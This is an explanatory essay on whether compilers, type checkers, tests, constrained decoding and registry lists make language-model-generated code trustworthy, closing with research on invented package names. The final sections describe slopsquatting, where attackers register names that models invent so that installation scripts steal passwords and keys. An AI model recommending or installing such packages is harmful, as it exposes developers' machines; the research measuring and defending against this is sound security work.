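# Does formal syntax make machine-generated code more trustworthy, or only more plausible?

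## What a compiler checks, and why code might deserve more trust than prose

A large language model produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. Its training data includes a great deal of source code, so it can write programs as well as prose. Source code has to obey a formal syntax, a set of exact rules that determine whether a text is a legal program in a given language, regardless of what the program does. Software can apply those rules without human judgement. Other software can run the program, test it, and in some cases prove things about it.

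Prose has no comparable checks. A sentence with the wrong date is as grammatical as one with the right date, so somebody has to look the date up. Many people infer that a language model's code deserves more trust than its prose. This is partly right, but how much more trust the code deserves depends on which errors a given check removes and how many wrong programs still pass it.

### How a language model writes a program

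Models write code the way they write everything else, one token (a character or short string of characters) at a time. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The model takes in the user's request and the partial program, and computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the program and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end. No step checks the program against the rules of the programming language. Training usually gives legal continuations high probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that the software will draw one.

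Early tokens also limit what can follow. Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* reports the security researcher Joseph Spracklen's explanation of how this leads models to invent names for packages (bundles of reusable code). According to Spracklen, the model produces the first part of a name and then completes it, even though no real package has a name that starts that way.

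Models still get the grammar right most of the time. In the tests of *CodeEval* (2026), syntax errors averaged 1.8%, against 12.4% for runtime and logic errors. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) offers an explanation. Spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent patterns, so mistakes there disappear as models grow. But a model can't work out a pet's birthday from patterns, so if it has not seen the date, it can only guess. The result is a hallucination, meaning output that refers to something that does not exist or states something false as fact. The paper behind that post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), gives a minimum error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

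A program contains both regular patterns and arbitrary facts. Brackets and indentation follow patterns, but the name of a particular function in a particular library is arbitrary, like a person's birthday. Making a model larger helps less with such names. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found that the largest models still fabricated answers to 85% of prompts about JavaScript and Rust packages that do not exist. We should therefore expect models to produce code that looks right well before they produce code that is correct.

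### From parsing to proof

Suppose a developer asks for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the model returns this:

```python
def is_leap(year: int) -> bool:
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The second line checks whether the year is divisible by four. The function omits the Gregorian calendar's exception that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. It is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, including 2000, but it wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year.

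A parser works out the grammatical structure of a text and rejects the text if it has none. It would reject this function if the colon were missing, but would accept it with `yaer` in place of `year` on the second line, because a misspelt name is still grammatically a name.

A type checker works out what kind of value each part of a program produces and rejects operations on the wrong kind. The first line of the leap-year function declares that it returns true or false, so a type checker would reject a second line that returned the bare remainder, which is a number. Mündler and colleagues give an example in TypeScript, a typed relative of JavaScript, where the program so far ends in the middle of a call to a function that expects text. Ending the line there with a semicolon would break the grammar. Passing the function a number, as the model CodeLlama 34B did, is grammatical, so only the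 type checker catches the mistake. Across the models they tested, they found that syntax caused only 6% of compile errors and failed type checks caused the other 94%. The leap-year function has no type errors, since it takes a whole number and returns true or false, as declared.

A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run, usually parsing and type-checking it along the way. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the compiler's job as preserving the source's meaning during this translation, and adds that compilers do not try to prove a program correct. Given the incorrect leap-year rule above, a compiler would produce machine code that faithfully implements the incorrect rule.

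Language models lack even that guarantee. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate into Python a C function that adds one to an integer. All three gave the same tidy answer, which was valid and correctly typed. But it behaves differently from the original when the result exceeds the largest value a C integer can hold, because Python returns the larger number while C leaves the outcome undefined.

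How much of this comes to light depends on the language. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) sorted tens of thousands of failed programs by cause. Arithmetic overflow, where a result is too large for the space reserved for it, made up 44% of the errors that occurred while Rust programs were running, but only about 4 to 5% in C, C++ and Java. The difference comes largely from Rust's checks, which halt the program on overflow. In the other three languages, the program continues with a wrong number.

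A test checks a program's behaviour rather than its form, by running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with an expected answer. The function here passes tests for 2023 and 2024, since it returns false for the first and true for the second. But it is wrong for three years in every 400, so even a hundred tests on randomly chosen years would miss the fault about 47% of the time. A test for 1900 would find it, but somebody would have to think of the exception to write that test.

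Whoever writes a test also has to know the correct answer. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, discuss this as the test-oracle problem. The expected result comes from an existing test, a reference program or a person's judgement, and running more tests does not verify any of those. For example, a developer who believes every fourth year is a leap year will write a test for 1900 that expects "true", and a function with the same mistake will pass it even though 1900 was not a leap year.

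Researchers who build automatic bug-fixing tools have long distinguished plausible fixes from correct ones. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) calls a fix "plausible" if the repaired program passes every test in the suite, and "correct" if it fixes the bug and changes nothing else. The leap-year function is plausible if it passes for 2023 and 2024, but it is correct only if it matches the calendar.

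A proof checker accepts a program only with a proof that, for every input, the program meets its specification, a statement of what it is supposed to do. No valid proof exists for this function if the specification includes the century exception, because 1900 is a counterexample. But if the specification is "true when four divides the year", the proof is trivial and the function is still wrong. Most software is not checked this rigorously. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) places programming in a middle ground, where developers can check far more automatically than with ordinary text, but mostly with tests that treat the program as a black box.

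### Willison, Krycho and the errors that show

The programmer Simon Willison made the best-known case for code in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025). He was answering developers who had lost confidence in the technology after seeing a model invent a function or a whole library. Willison thought they were worrying about the wrong thing, because running the code produces an error straight away, and the developer can fix the problem or paste the error back into the model. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands in a loop, can do this without help. Prose has no equivalent check, so a false claim in an essay survives until a reader with the right knowledge notices it.

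The leap-year function shows what he means. Python's standard library has a function `calendar.isleap`. Had the model written `calendar.is_leap`, which does not exist, the program would have stopped with an error naming the missing function, and the repair would have taken a minute. The version with `year % 4 == 0` never raises an error. Of the two mistakes, the invented name is much the better one to have. (Invented package names are a partial exception, because an attacker can register the name, after which the code runs.)

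Code can also be faster to check than prose. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Reading code to see whether it is right is tedious too, but with good tests already in place, anyone can check a new solution in seconds. That is a demanding condition, because someone must first write tests that cover enough cases.

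Willison does not treat a successful run as proof that code is correct. He thinks the real risk is the mistakes that no compiler or interpreter catches, which he says happen all the time. He also warns that good variable names and a clean layout can lull the reader into trusting the code, much as a fluent chatbot answer does. Whether working code has this effect on reviewers is a question for experiments. He recommends testing the code by hand.

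A week later, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly* (2025), the software developer Chris Krycho accepted all of this for the sake of argument but drew the opposite lesson. Whether a function exists is "statically knowable", meaning it can be checked without running the code. Krycho argued that a tool that gets this wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too. He concluded that the developers whose confidence crashed had reasoned well, and that anyone who uses these models productively has already learned to expect errors everywhere.

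Both men agree that visible errors are the least troublesome. They disagree about what a visible error is evidence of, which is partly a factual question. Nogueira and colleagues fed error messages back to models whose programs had failed, and allowed up to two more attempts. Where a program had called an undeclared function, the error went away 86% of the time, but only 7.9% of the programs ended up passing all their tests, while 78.4% no longer had the fault but were still wrong. Even when the error was a forgotten import, which is about the simplest to repair, only 12.4% of the programs ended up fully working. This fits Krycho's suspicion, but the support is weaker than it looks because the figures come from contest problems and mostly small, older models, and cover only programs that had already failed. A hard problem could also cause both the visible error and the hidden one.

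Krycho's argument gives readers a reason to distrust the rest of a program when they find an invented function, but finding none is a poor reason to trust it. If Kalai and colleagues are right about which errors disappear first, a better model will invent fewer functions but still make some of the hidden errors, so its users will have less warning of them.

### What a pass is worth

How far passing a check makes a program trustworthy, rather than merely plausible, depends on the check's false-pass rate, the share of wrong programs it accepts. Suppose a model that is right 60% of the time writes a hundred programs, and all 60 right ones pass the check. If the check also accepts half of the 40 wrong ones, 80 programs pass and 75% of those are right. If it accepts one wrong program in twenty, 62 pass and about 97% of those are right. If it accepts every wrong program, all 100 pass and the share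 that is right stays at 60%.

In general, with *p* for the share of programs that are right and *b* for the false-pass rate:

chance that a passing program is right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses a fuller version that also allows for checks that reject some correct programs. The more a check raises this number above *p*, the more trust it adds. When *b* is close to 1, a program that passes is plausible in the bug-fixers' sense, but about as likely to be correct as it was before the check.

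The chance that a compiling program is right is the share of all programs that are right divided by the share that compile. If 98% of a model's programs compile and 60% are right, that chance is 60 divided by 98, or 61%, no matter how sophisticated the compiler's checks are. The better models now have compile rates close to 100% in common languages, so a successful compile gives almost no information about which of their programs are right.

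*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) classified the failed contest programs of two older models. Six of GPT-4o's 199 failures were compile errors, so 97% of its wrong programs compiled. A Claude model had 31 compile errors among 115 failures, so 73% compiled. The table applies these rates, and two more for tests, to a model that is right 60% of the time.

| Check | False-pass rate | Chance that a passing program is right |
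|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 60% |
| Compiling, GPT-4o's failures | 97% | 61% |
| Compiling, Claude's failures | 73% | 67% |
| Accepts half of the wrong programs | 50% | 75% |
| Short test suite, GPT-4o | 31% | 83% |
| Accepts one wrong program in twenty | 5% | 97% |
| The same test suite, Vicuna-7B | 1.5% | 99% |

By this measure, the compiler is more useful for the sloppier model, because it can detect more of that model's wrong programs.

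The two test-suite rows come from Iyengar, who took the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and used a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. Across 17 models, the stronger the model, the larger the share of its wrong programs that passed the original tests. That share was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% for GPT-4o. This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and, like the leap-year function, fail only on unusual inputs that a short test suite leaves out.

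A strong model's passing code can still be more reliable than a weak model's, because *p* rises as well. If a model is right 10% of the time and has a false-pass rate of 1.5%, 88% of its passing programs are right. If a model is right 90% of the time and has a false-pass rate of 31%, the figure is 97%. But in the second case most of the assurance comes from the model's own accuracy, and the tests add only seven percentage points.

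A developer also can't make up for a weak check by retrying. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the common practice of generating programs until one passes the tests. Retrying makes it more likely that some program passes, but it doesn't change how often incorrect programs pass, so accuracy reaches a limit that more computing power can't raise.

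### Checks as feedback

The points above concern what the owner of a finished program may conclude when it passes a check. Checks can also provide feedback while the model is writing or learning, and even a weak check can be valuable for this. In the formula, this feedback can raise *p* itself.

In an everyday repair loop, the compiler reports an undeclared name, the model rewrites the line, and some programs that would have failed now work. But a loop can also stop too early. Trail of Bits describes a developer who asked Claude to stop a plagiarism-detection tool from crashing. Claude wrongly blamed a complicated function and rewrote it, which stopped the crash but left the tool's output empty. The real cause was a clash between two file names that differed only in capitalisation. Checking only for a crash was not enough to catch the mistake, but the tool's own unit tests did fail on the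 new version.

Training uses the same feedback on a far larger scale, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each problem, the model produces several programs, an automatic check scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make programs like the high-scoring ones more probable. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Verification is easier when checks are fast and can be run at scale, and code comfortably meets both conditions. The training run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) called a program verifier about 200,000 times. Its scoring gave partial credit to code that built but did not verify, so a rising score reflected progress through the stages of the check, but did not establish that the model had become better at writing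 programs that verify.

The check need not be very accurate for a model to learn from it. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of training mathematically and found that the outcome depends on the rate at which right answers pass minus the rate at which wrong answers pass. If the difference is positive, wrong answers die out over training, and errors in the check mainly slow this down; if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Their experiments on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards showed the same change at zero. So if right programs always pass, a model can learn with any false-pass rate below 100%. A check that accepts half of all wrong programs can still train a model, even though it leaves a developer with a one-in-four chance of being misled by a pass.

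Random errors in rewards average out over many attempts, but a weak test suite makes the same error every time. A leap-year suite that covers only 2023 and 2024 always accepts `year % 4 == 0` and rewards it as fully as the right rule. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public training collections in which 25 to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. To measure the effect of such gaps, Zhang trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 Python problems. One was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using a replacement set of about a hundred. About 48% of the solutions that passed the short suite but would have failed the long one had real bugs, and the rest reflected quirks of the tests. The weak tests inflated the training score by more than eight points, but the two copies ended 0.2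 percentage points apart on new problems. The weak tests therefore left the model about as capable as the strict tests did, at least for models of this size over 400 training steps.

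## Output forced to fit a grammar or a type system

A check can also act earlier, while the model is still generating tokens. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would make valid text impossible, so any output the model finishes is well formed. This makes it a good way to test what correct form contributes by itself.

### Striking out illegal tokens

Constrained decoding adds a token only if the resulting text could still be extended into a legal one. Mündler and colleagues call the component that checks this a completion engine. An ordinary parser can't do this check because it is built for finished texts, and half a program is nearly always illegal as it stands. Most systems check the whole vocabulary at each step, set the probability of every illegal token to zero, and rescale the rest to sum to one. Mündler and colleagues draw a token first and draw again only if it is illegal,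 which is faster when the check is slow. The token that ends the text is allowed only if the text is already complete.

Take an example in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data as named fields. A JSON schema lists the fields a record must have and the kind of value that goes in each. Suppose a schema requires a "name" made of text and an "age" that is a whole number, and the model has to fill it in from the sentence "Ana Ruiz joined the firm at 27 and is now 43." So far it has written this:

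```
{"name": "Ana Ruiz", "age":
```

The table gives made-up probabilities for the next token.

| Next token | Model's probability | Legal here? | After striking out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` (opens a piece of text) | 40% | No | 0% |
| `27` | 30% | Yes | 60% |
| `43` | 20% | Yes | 40% |
| `unknown` | 10% | No | 0% |

The record will now contain a number, but probably the wrong one. The constraint doubled the chance of the right age, from 20% to 40%, but it also doubled the chance of the wrong age, from 30% to 60%. A stricter schema that required an age between 0 and 120 would make no difference, since both numbers are in that range.

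The constraint can also hide a problem. If the sentence had not mentioned an age, an unconstrained model might have written `unknown`, and the program reading the record would have stopped with an error. Under the constraint, the model has to supply a number, and nothing in the record shows that it is a guess. The schema's author can prevent this by allowing an empty value, but has to foresee the need for one.

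*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) points out a further weakness. When the software blocks tokens, it doesn't account for where the remaining ones are likely to lead, so it can push a model into text that the model would almost never have produced by itself.

### Valid records with wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how often a valid record is also correct. They gave 21 models a source, a question and a schema, then compared every value in the answer with a reference record that people had checked. The sources were Wikipedia paragraphs, scanned documents and recorded meetings, all provided as text so that the results would not depend on image or speech recognition.

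On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time. It got 82.5% of individual values right, but the entire record right only 48.6% of the time. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of values right on Wikipedia text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings. In one meeting, the participants described a target market aged 15 to 35, and a model filled in "25 to 35". Schema validation could not catch that error, and a reader would need the transcript to notice it.

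The scoring is strict, so these figures overstate the problem somewhat. "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. A softer score that gives credit for shared words puts GPT-5.4 at 88.7% on Wikipedia text and raises the best result on meetings from 23.7% to 46.4%. That still leaves a large gap between validity and accuracy. (The company behind the benchmark also entered a model of its own, which came sixth.)

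In most of these runs, the models saw the schema only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues also tried enforcing it, using three models and the 115 meeting records. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of valid records rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, and the share of correct values rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. But an invalid record scores zero, so the second figure goes up whenever more records are valid. Dividing it by the share of valid records gives the accuracy within those records, which was 27.6% before enforcement and 28.2% after. The corresponding figures were 24.6% and 24.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 20.7% and 21.4% for GPT-5.4. Enforcement gave the Gemini models more valid records, but it didn't make a valid record much more reliable for any of the three models. Similarly, in the age example, the right answer had two chances in five among the legal answers both before and after the illegal ones were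 struck out.

Some earlier benchmarks could not have revealed wrong values in correctly structured output. JSONSchemaBench, from 2025, covers about 10,000 real schemas but scores compliance and speed, not content. LLMStructBench, from 2026, examined the content that 22 models produced and, according to Singh and colleagues, also found such errors.

### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

In the age example, the constraint did not change the model's preference between the two numbers. Researchers disagree about whether this holds when the model has to work out its answer.

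*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute by reporting that strict formats made reasoning worse. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76.0% right in plain text but 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with a particular schema, even though nearly all of its JSON was readable. Another task, joining the last letters of four names, revealed one cause. In OpenAI's JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. On tasks that only required choosing from a fixed list, JSON mode did as well as free text or better.

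Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) on behalf of .txt, which sells structured-output software. He found that the prompts for the two conditions differed. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving a schema. Kurt reran the tests on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and structured output came out slightly ahead on all three tasks, including 77% to 73% on the last-letter task. His criticism of the prompts is convincing, but his own results are weaker evidence. The gap on the last-letter task is only six questions out of 150, and his schema limited the answer to four capital letters, which gave the decoder information about the answer as well as its format.

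Lee and colleagues then separately measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it. Across six open-weight models (models that anyone can download), accuracy averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy.

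Three of the four commercial models tested lost little or nothing when they were only asked to use a format. But when the software enforced an XML grammar on one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, its maths score fell by 59 points. The output was valid XML, but the model had filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found a large loss in Claude Haiku 4.5, which had resisted the effect in Lee and colleagues' tests. On hard competition maths, its score fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt asked for JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Fan's explanation is that a model working near its limit can't reason and format at the same time. This is hard to test, because the two Claude models did equally well on these problems in free text, so nobody could have predicted from those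 scores which would suffer. Much of Haiku's loss also occurred simply because its long JSON answers ran into the length limit. Fan's schema required a restatement of the problem, the known values, an approach and verified steps, whereas Lee and colleagues asked only for reasoning and an answer. That difference probably accounts for much of the disagreement about Haiku. But the length limit can't explain all the losses, since GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as high.

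Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm when the comparison is fair. They prove that, if the correct answer is itself legal, striking out illegal tokens can't make it less likely:

P(correct answer, constrained) = P(correct answer) / Z

At each token of the correct answer, the legal tokens have some total probability, and Z is the product of these totals. Z can't exceed 1, so the correct answer's probability can't fall. In the age example, Z is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is why the chance of `43` doubled.

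The proof is narrower than it seems, because it treats the model's reasoning as fixed and covers only constraints on the final answer. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so part of the guaranteed gain is in readability. In experiments on open-weight models, constrained output matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and expected format were the same. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules about the answer itself, such as its exact number of letters.

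The newest results suggest the opposite. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking for JSON barely lowered accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems, while enforcing the grammar lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The test used only three fairly small models, so it can't settle the question. But it covers a case that Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't, because separate thinking was switched off and any reasoning had to go inside the JSON.

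Researchers agree more about the remedy than about the cause. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely and format its answer afterwards, and in Fan's tests the same approach brought Haiku back from 54.3% to 82.0%. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does this in one pass by leaving the model unconstrained until it has finished reasoning, then enforcing the format of the final answer only. Every output was valid, and the method added only 5 to 20 tokens. A developer who needs valid JSON therefore has little reason to impose the format while the model is still working out its answer.

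### Enforcing types

A grammar is a weak constraint on code, because nearly all the compile errors Mündler and colleagues found were type errors. So they built a completion engine for TypeScript that also enforces types.

As the model writes, the engine records the type of each variable and the types that each function accepts and returns. In one program, CodeLlama 34B mistakenly passed a number, `num`, to `parseInt`, a function that expects text. When the program so far ends with `parseInt(num`, the engine can't reject `num` outright, because a longer expression that begins with `num` might still produce text. So it searches the operations available on a number, then those available on each result, for a way to produce text. It finds `num.toString()`, so it lets the model continue with `.toString` but not close the argument at `num`. Under this constraint, CodeLlama 34B wrote `num.toString()`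 and completed the program correctly. The search also allows `num.isFinite().toString()`, which produces the text "true" or "false", and `parseInt` can't use either.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Type constraints cut compile errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Enforcing syntax alone, even perfectly, would have removed only 9.0% and 4.9%. But the share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% when the models wrote code from a description, and by 5.0% when they translated it from Python. These are relative increases. For Gemma 2 27B on HumanEval, for example, the share rose from 69.5% to 71.2%.

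The reported figures show where the improvement went. The table combines all six models' results on the HumanEval writing task, 3,816 programs in total. The last two rows are calculated from rounded percentages and could be off by a couple of programs.

| Result | Unconstrained | Type-constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 292 | 94 |
| Compiles but fails the tests | 1,332 | 1,458 |
| Passes the tests | 2,192 | 2,264 |

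Of the 1,624 wrong programs in the first column, 82% already compiled, so the method left them unchanged. The method got 198 programs to compile, but only about 72 of them passed the tests. The other 126 now compiled but were still wrong.

The constraint produced more correct programs, but it made compiling slightly weaker evidence that a program was correct. The share of compiled programs that passed their tests fell from 62.2% to 60.8%. The share of incorrect programs that compiled rose from 82% to 94%, because the constraint had already removed most of the errors that the compiler could detect.

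The share of rescued programs that work depends on the model. Across both problem sets, 15 of the 21 programs rescued for Qwen2.5 32B were correct, compared with about 15 of 99 for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. A strong model's compile error is more likely to be a small mistake in an otherwise sound program. For example, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a correct loop to find a number's largest divisor but left out what to return if the loop found none. The engine required one more statement, and the model correctly added `return 1`, though `return 0` would also have passed the type checker.

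The gain was much larger, at 37%, for repairing programs that did not compile. This fits the explanation, since every one of those programs had an error of the kind the method prevents.

The 94 programs that still failed to compile show that blocking tokens one at a time is short-sighted. The engine guarantees a well-typed program only if the model finishes one, and sometimes the model didn't. In one case, the engine stopped CodeLlama from calling `.sort` on a number. The model wrote `.toString` instead, then kept adding operations to the same expression without finishing it.

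Newer models make fewer type errors on problems this simple, so the method has less to fix. Mündler and colleagues expect the method to help more with harder tasks and less common languages. They cite compile-error rates of 40 to 60% in OCaml and Haskell for the leading models of early 2025.

### Restricting package names to a registry's list

A type checker can determine from a program and its libraries whether an operation is legal, but not whether a package exists, because that depends on what people have published. A registry, the public store from which developers install packages, has a complete list of package names, which a completion engine can use as its grammar. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for PyPI, the main Python registry.

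PackMonitor does nothing until the model writes the command `pip install` in a block of code. From there until the end of the line, it allows only tokens that continue or complete one of the 706,618 names on its list, and it allows a space or a new line only once the name is complete. To make this fast, Liu and colleagues compile the list in advance into an automaton, a map of which characters may follow each possible beginning of a name. Building the automaton takes about four seconds, but loading a saved copy takes less than a tenth of a second.

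PackMonitor was tested on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 and 2024. Without it, between 3% and 8% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. With it, every package recommended by every model existed, but responses took 7 to 28% longer. Retraining two of the models on examples without invented names had reduced the problem but not eliminated it, and had made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek Coder's score on HumanEval fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor did not change the HumanEval scores, but this was close to inevitable because HumanEval asks for short functions, which seldom require an installation command.

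The zero follows from the design if the list is accurate and the name comes after `pip install`. Liu and colleagues did not cover names that appear elsewhere, such as in a project's `requirements.txt` file, or agents that install packages themselves.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the package is the right one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that starts to write `google-protobuf` for Google's Protocol Buffers library, although that name is not on the list. PackMonitor blocks the name, but only at the token where it stops matching any name on the list. By then the model may have written `google-`, and it has to finish with a real package whose name begins that way, such as `google-cloud-storage`, which does a different job. Most of the models recommended about as many packages with PackMonitor as without it, which suggests that they often gave a real name where they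 would otherwise have invented one. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the real name was suitable. An unsuitable package installs without the error that an invented name would normally cause.

A package on the list may still be unsafe. Anyone can publish on PyPI, so if an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent, PackMonitor will allow it after the next update of the list. Liu and colleagues recommend regular updates because the tool would otherwise block genuine new packages. An organisation can avoid this problem by replacing the PyPI list with a list of packages that its own staff have reviewed, but the safety of those packages would depend on the quality of the review.

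## Package names that do not exist

A language's grammar does not stop a model from naming a package that nobody has published. In Python, any well-formed name is legal after `import` or `pip install`. A decoder can rule out unpublished names by restricting package names to a registry's list, as Liu and colleagues did.

The mistake normally shows up at installation. In *npx Confusion*, Charlie Eriksen describes running a command from a library's documentation that should have downloaded and started a tool from npm, the main JavaScript registry. The registry had no package of that name, so the command stopped with a "404 Not Found" error. The documentation was at fault, but npm would have returned the same error for a name a model had made up. Willison had errors like this in mind when he called invented names the least dangerous kind of mistake.

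If a stranger had registered the name first, the command would have shown Eriksen the package's name and asked whether to proceed. He says he would have pressed "y", as everyone does, and that nothing in the prompt shows whether the package is malware.

Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). Installing a package can also run code from it immediately. Dania Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, describes packages whose installation script collects passwords and access keys from the machine and sends them to the attacker. The script finishes before the developer runs the program or its tests.

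Invented package names are the main counterexample to the idea that the machine will catch the mistake. The registry rejects an invented name until someone registers it, then accepts it every time, although the model's output and the developer's command are the same as before. The false-pass rate of most checks depends on the check and on which mistakes happen to occur, but here an attacker can choose a particular mistake and make it pass. Registration also disables the repair loop, because the agent no longer gets the 404 error that would have led it to look for another package.

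Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. It resembles typosquatting, where an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular name and waits for somebody to mistype it. A slopsquatter has to predict which names models will invent, so the danger depends on how often models invent names and how often they repeat the same ones.

### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, reports the first large measurement of nonexistent package names in generated code. Sixteen models each generated Python code for about 19,200 requests, and 14 of them also generated JavaScript code for about as many, giving 576,000 samples. About half of the requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular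 packages.

A program's import statements don't reliably show which packages it needs, because an import statement names a module, and the package that supplies the module may have a different name. For example, developers run `pip install tabula-py` but then write `import tabula`. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected the installation commands that models happened to give, which appeared in about 7% of the output. They also asked each model to list the packages needed, once for the code it had written and once for the original request. They then checked every name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

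The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist. The nonexistent names included 205,474 different ones. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all versions of GPT, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate overall, at 3.59%, and the lowest rate among the open models was 13.63%.

Many of these names were predictable. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never appeared again. An attacker can find out which names recur by repeating a request a few times. Making the model's output less random would not remove the persistent names, since they are often its most probable output.

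Only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, and almost half were at least six characters away, so most were not misspellings. npm blocks new names that are too similar to existing ones, but that rule can't stop a name that doesn't resemble an existing one. More reassuringly, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model, which limits how many people an attacker could reach by registering one of them.

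### Churilov's replication

Churilov, an independent researcher, put the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The table shows how often the answers included nonexistent packages, as a share of all packages mentioned and of all answers.

| Model | Invented, of all package mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
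| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages among those it mentioned, but the lowest share of answers containing one. It returned no usable code for 31.5% of the requests, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 had closed, at least for this model.

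These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026. Churilov has withdrawn the widely quoted rates of 4.62% to 6.10% from earlier versions. The largest error was treating a module's name as a package's name, which counted a correct import statement as an invention whenever no package had the same name as the module. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this accounted for 189 of the 1,394 supposed inventions. Another 51 were names of packages that already existed but were missing from an outdated list, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. After a few smaller corrections, 1,098 remained.

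For the new version, Churilov looked up each name on the live registries, using two separate methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented if no package had that name when the model wrote it, even if someone registered it later.

A similar error affects other studies. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) point out that modules that come with a language, such as Python's `math`, are not in any registry. Counting them as inventions raised the measured rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Even specialists evidently find it difficult to decide automatically whether a name is invented.

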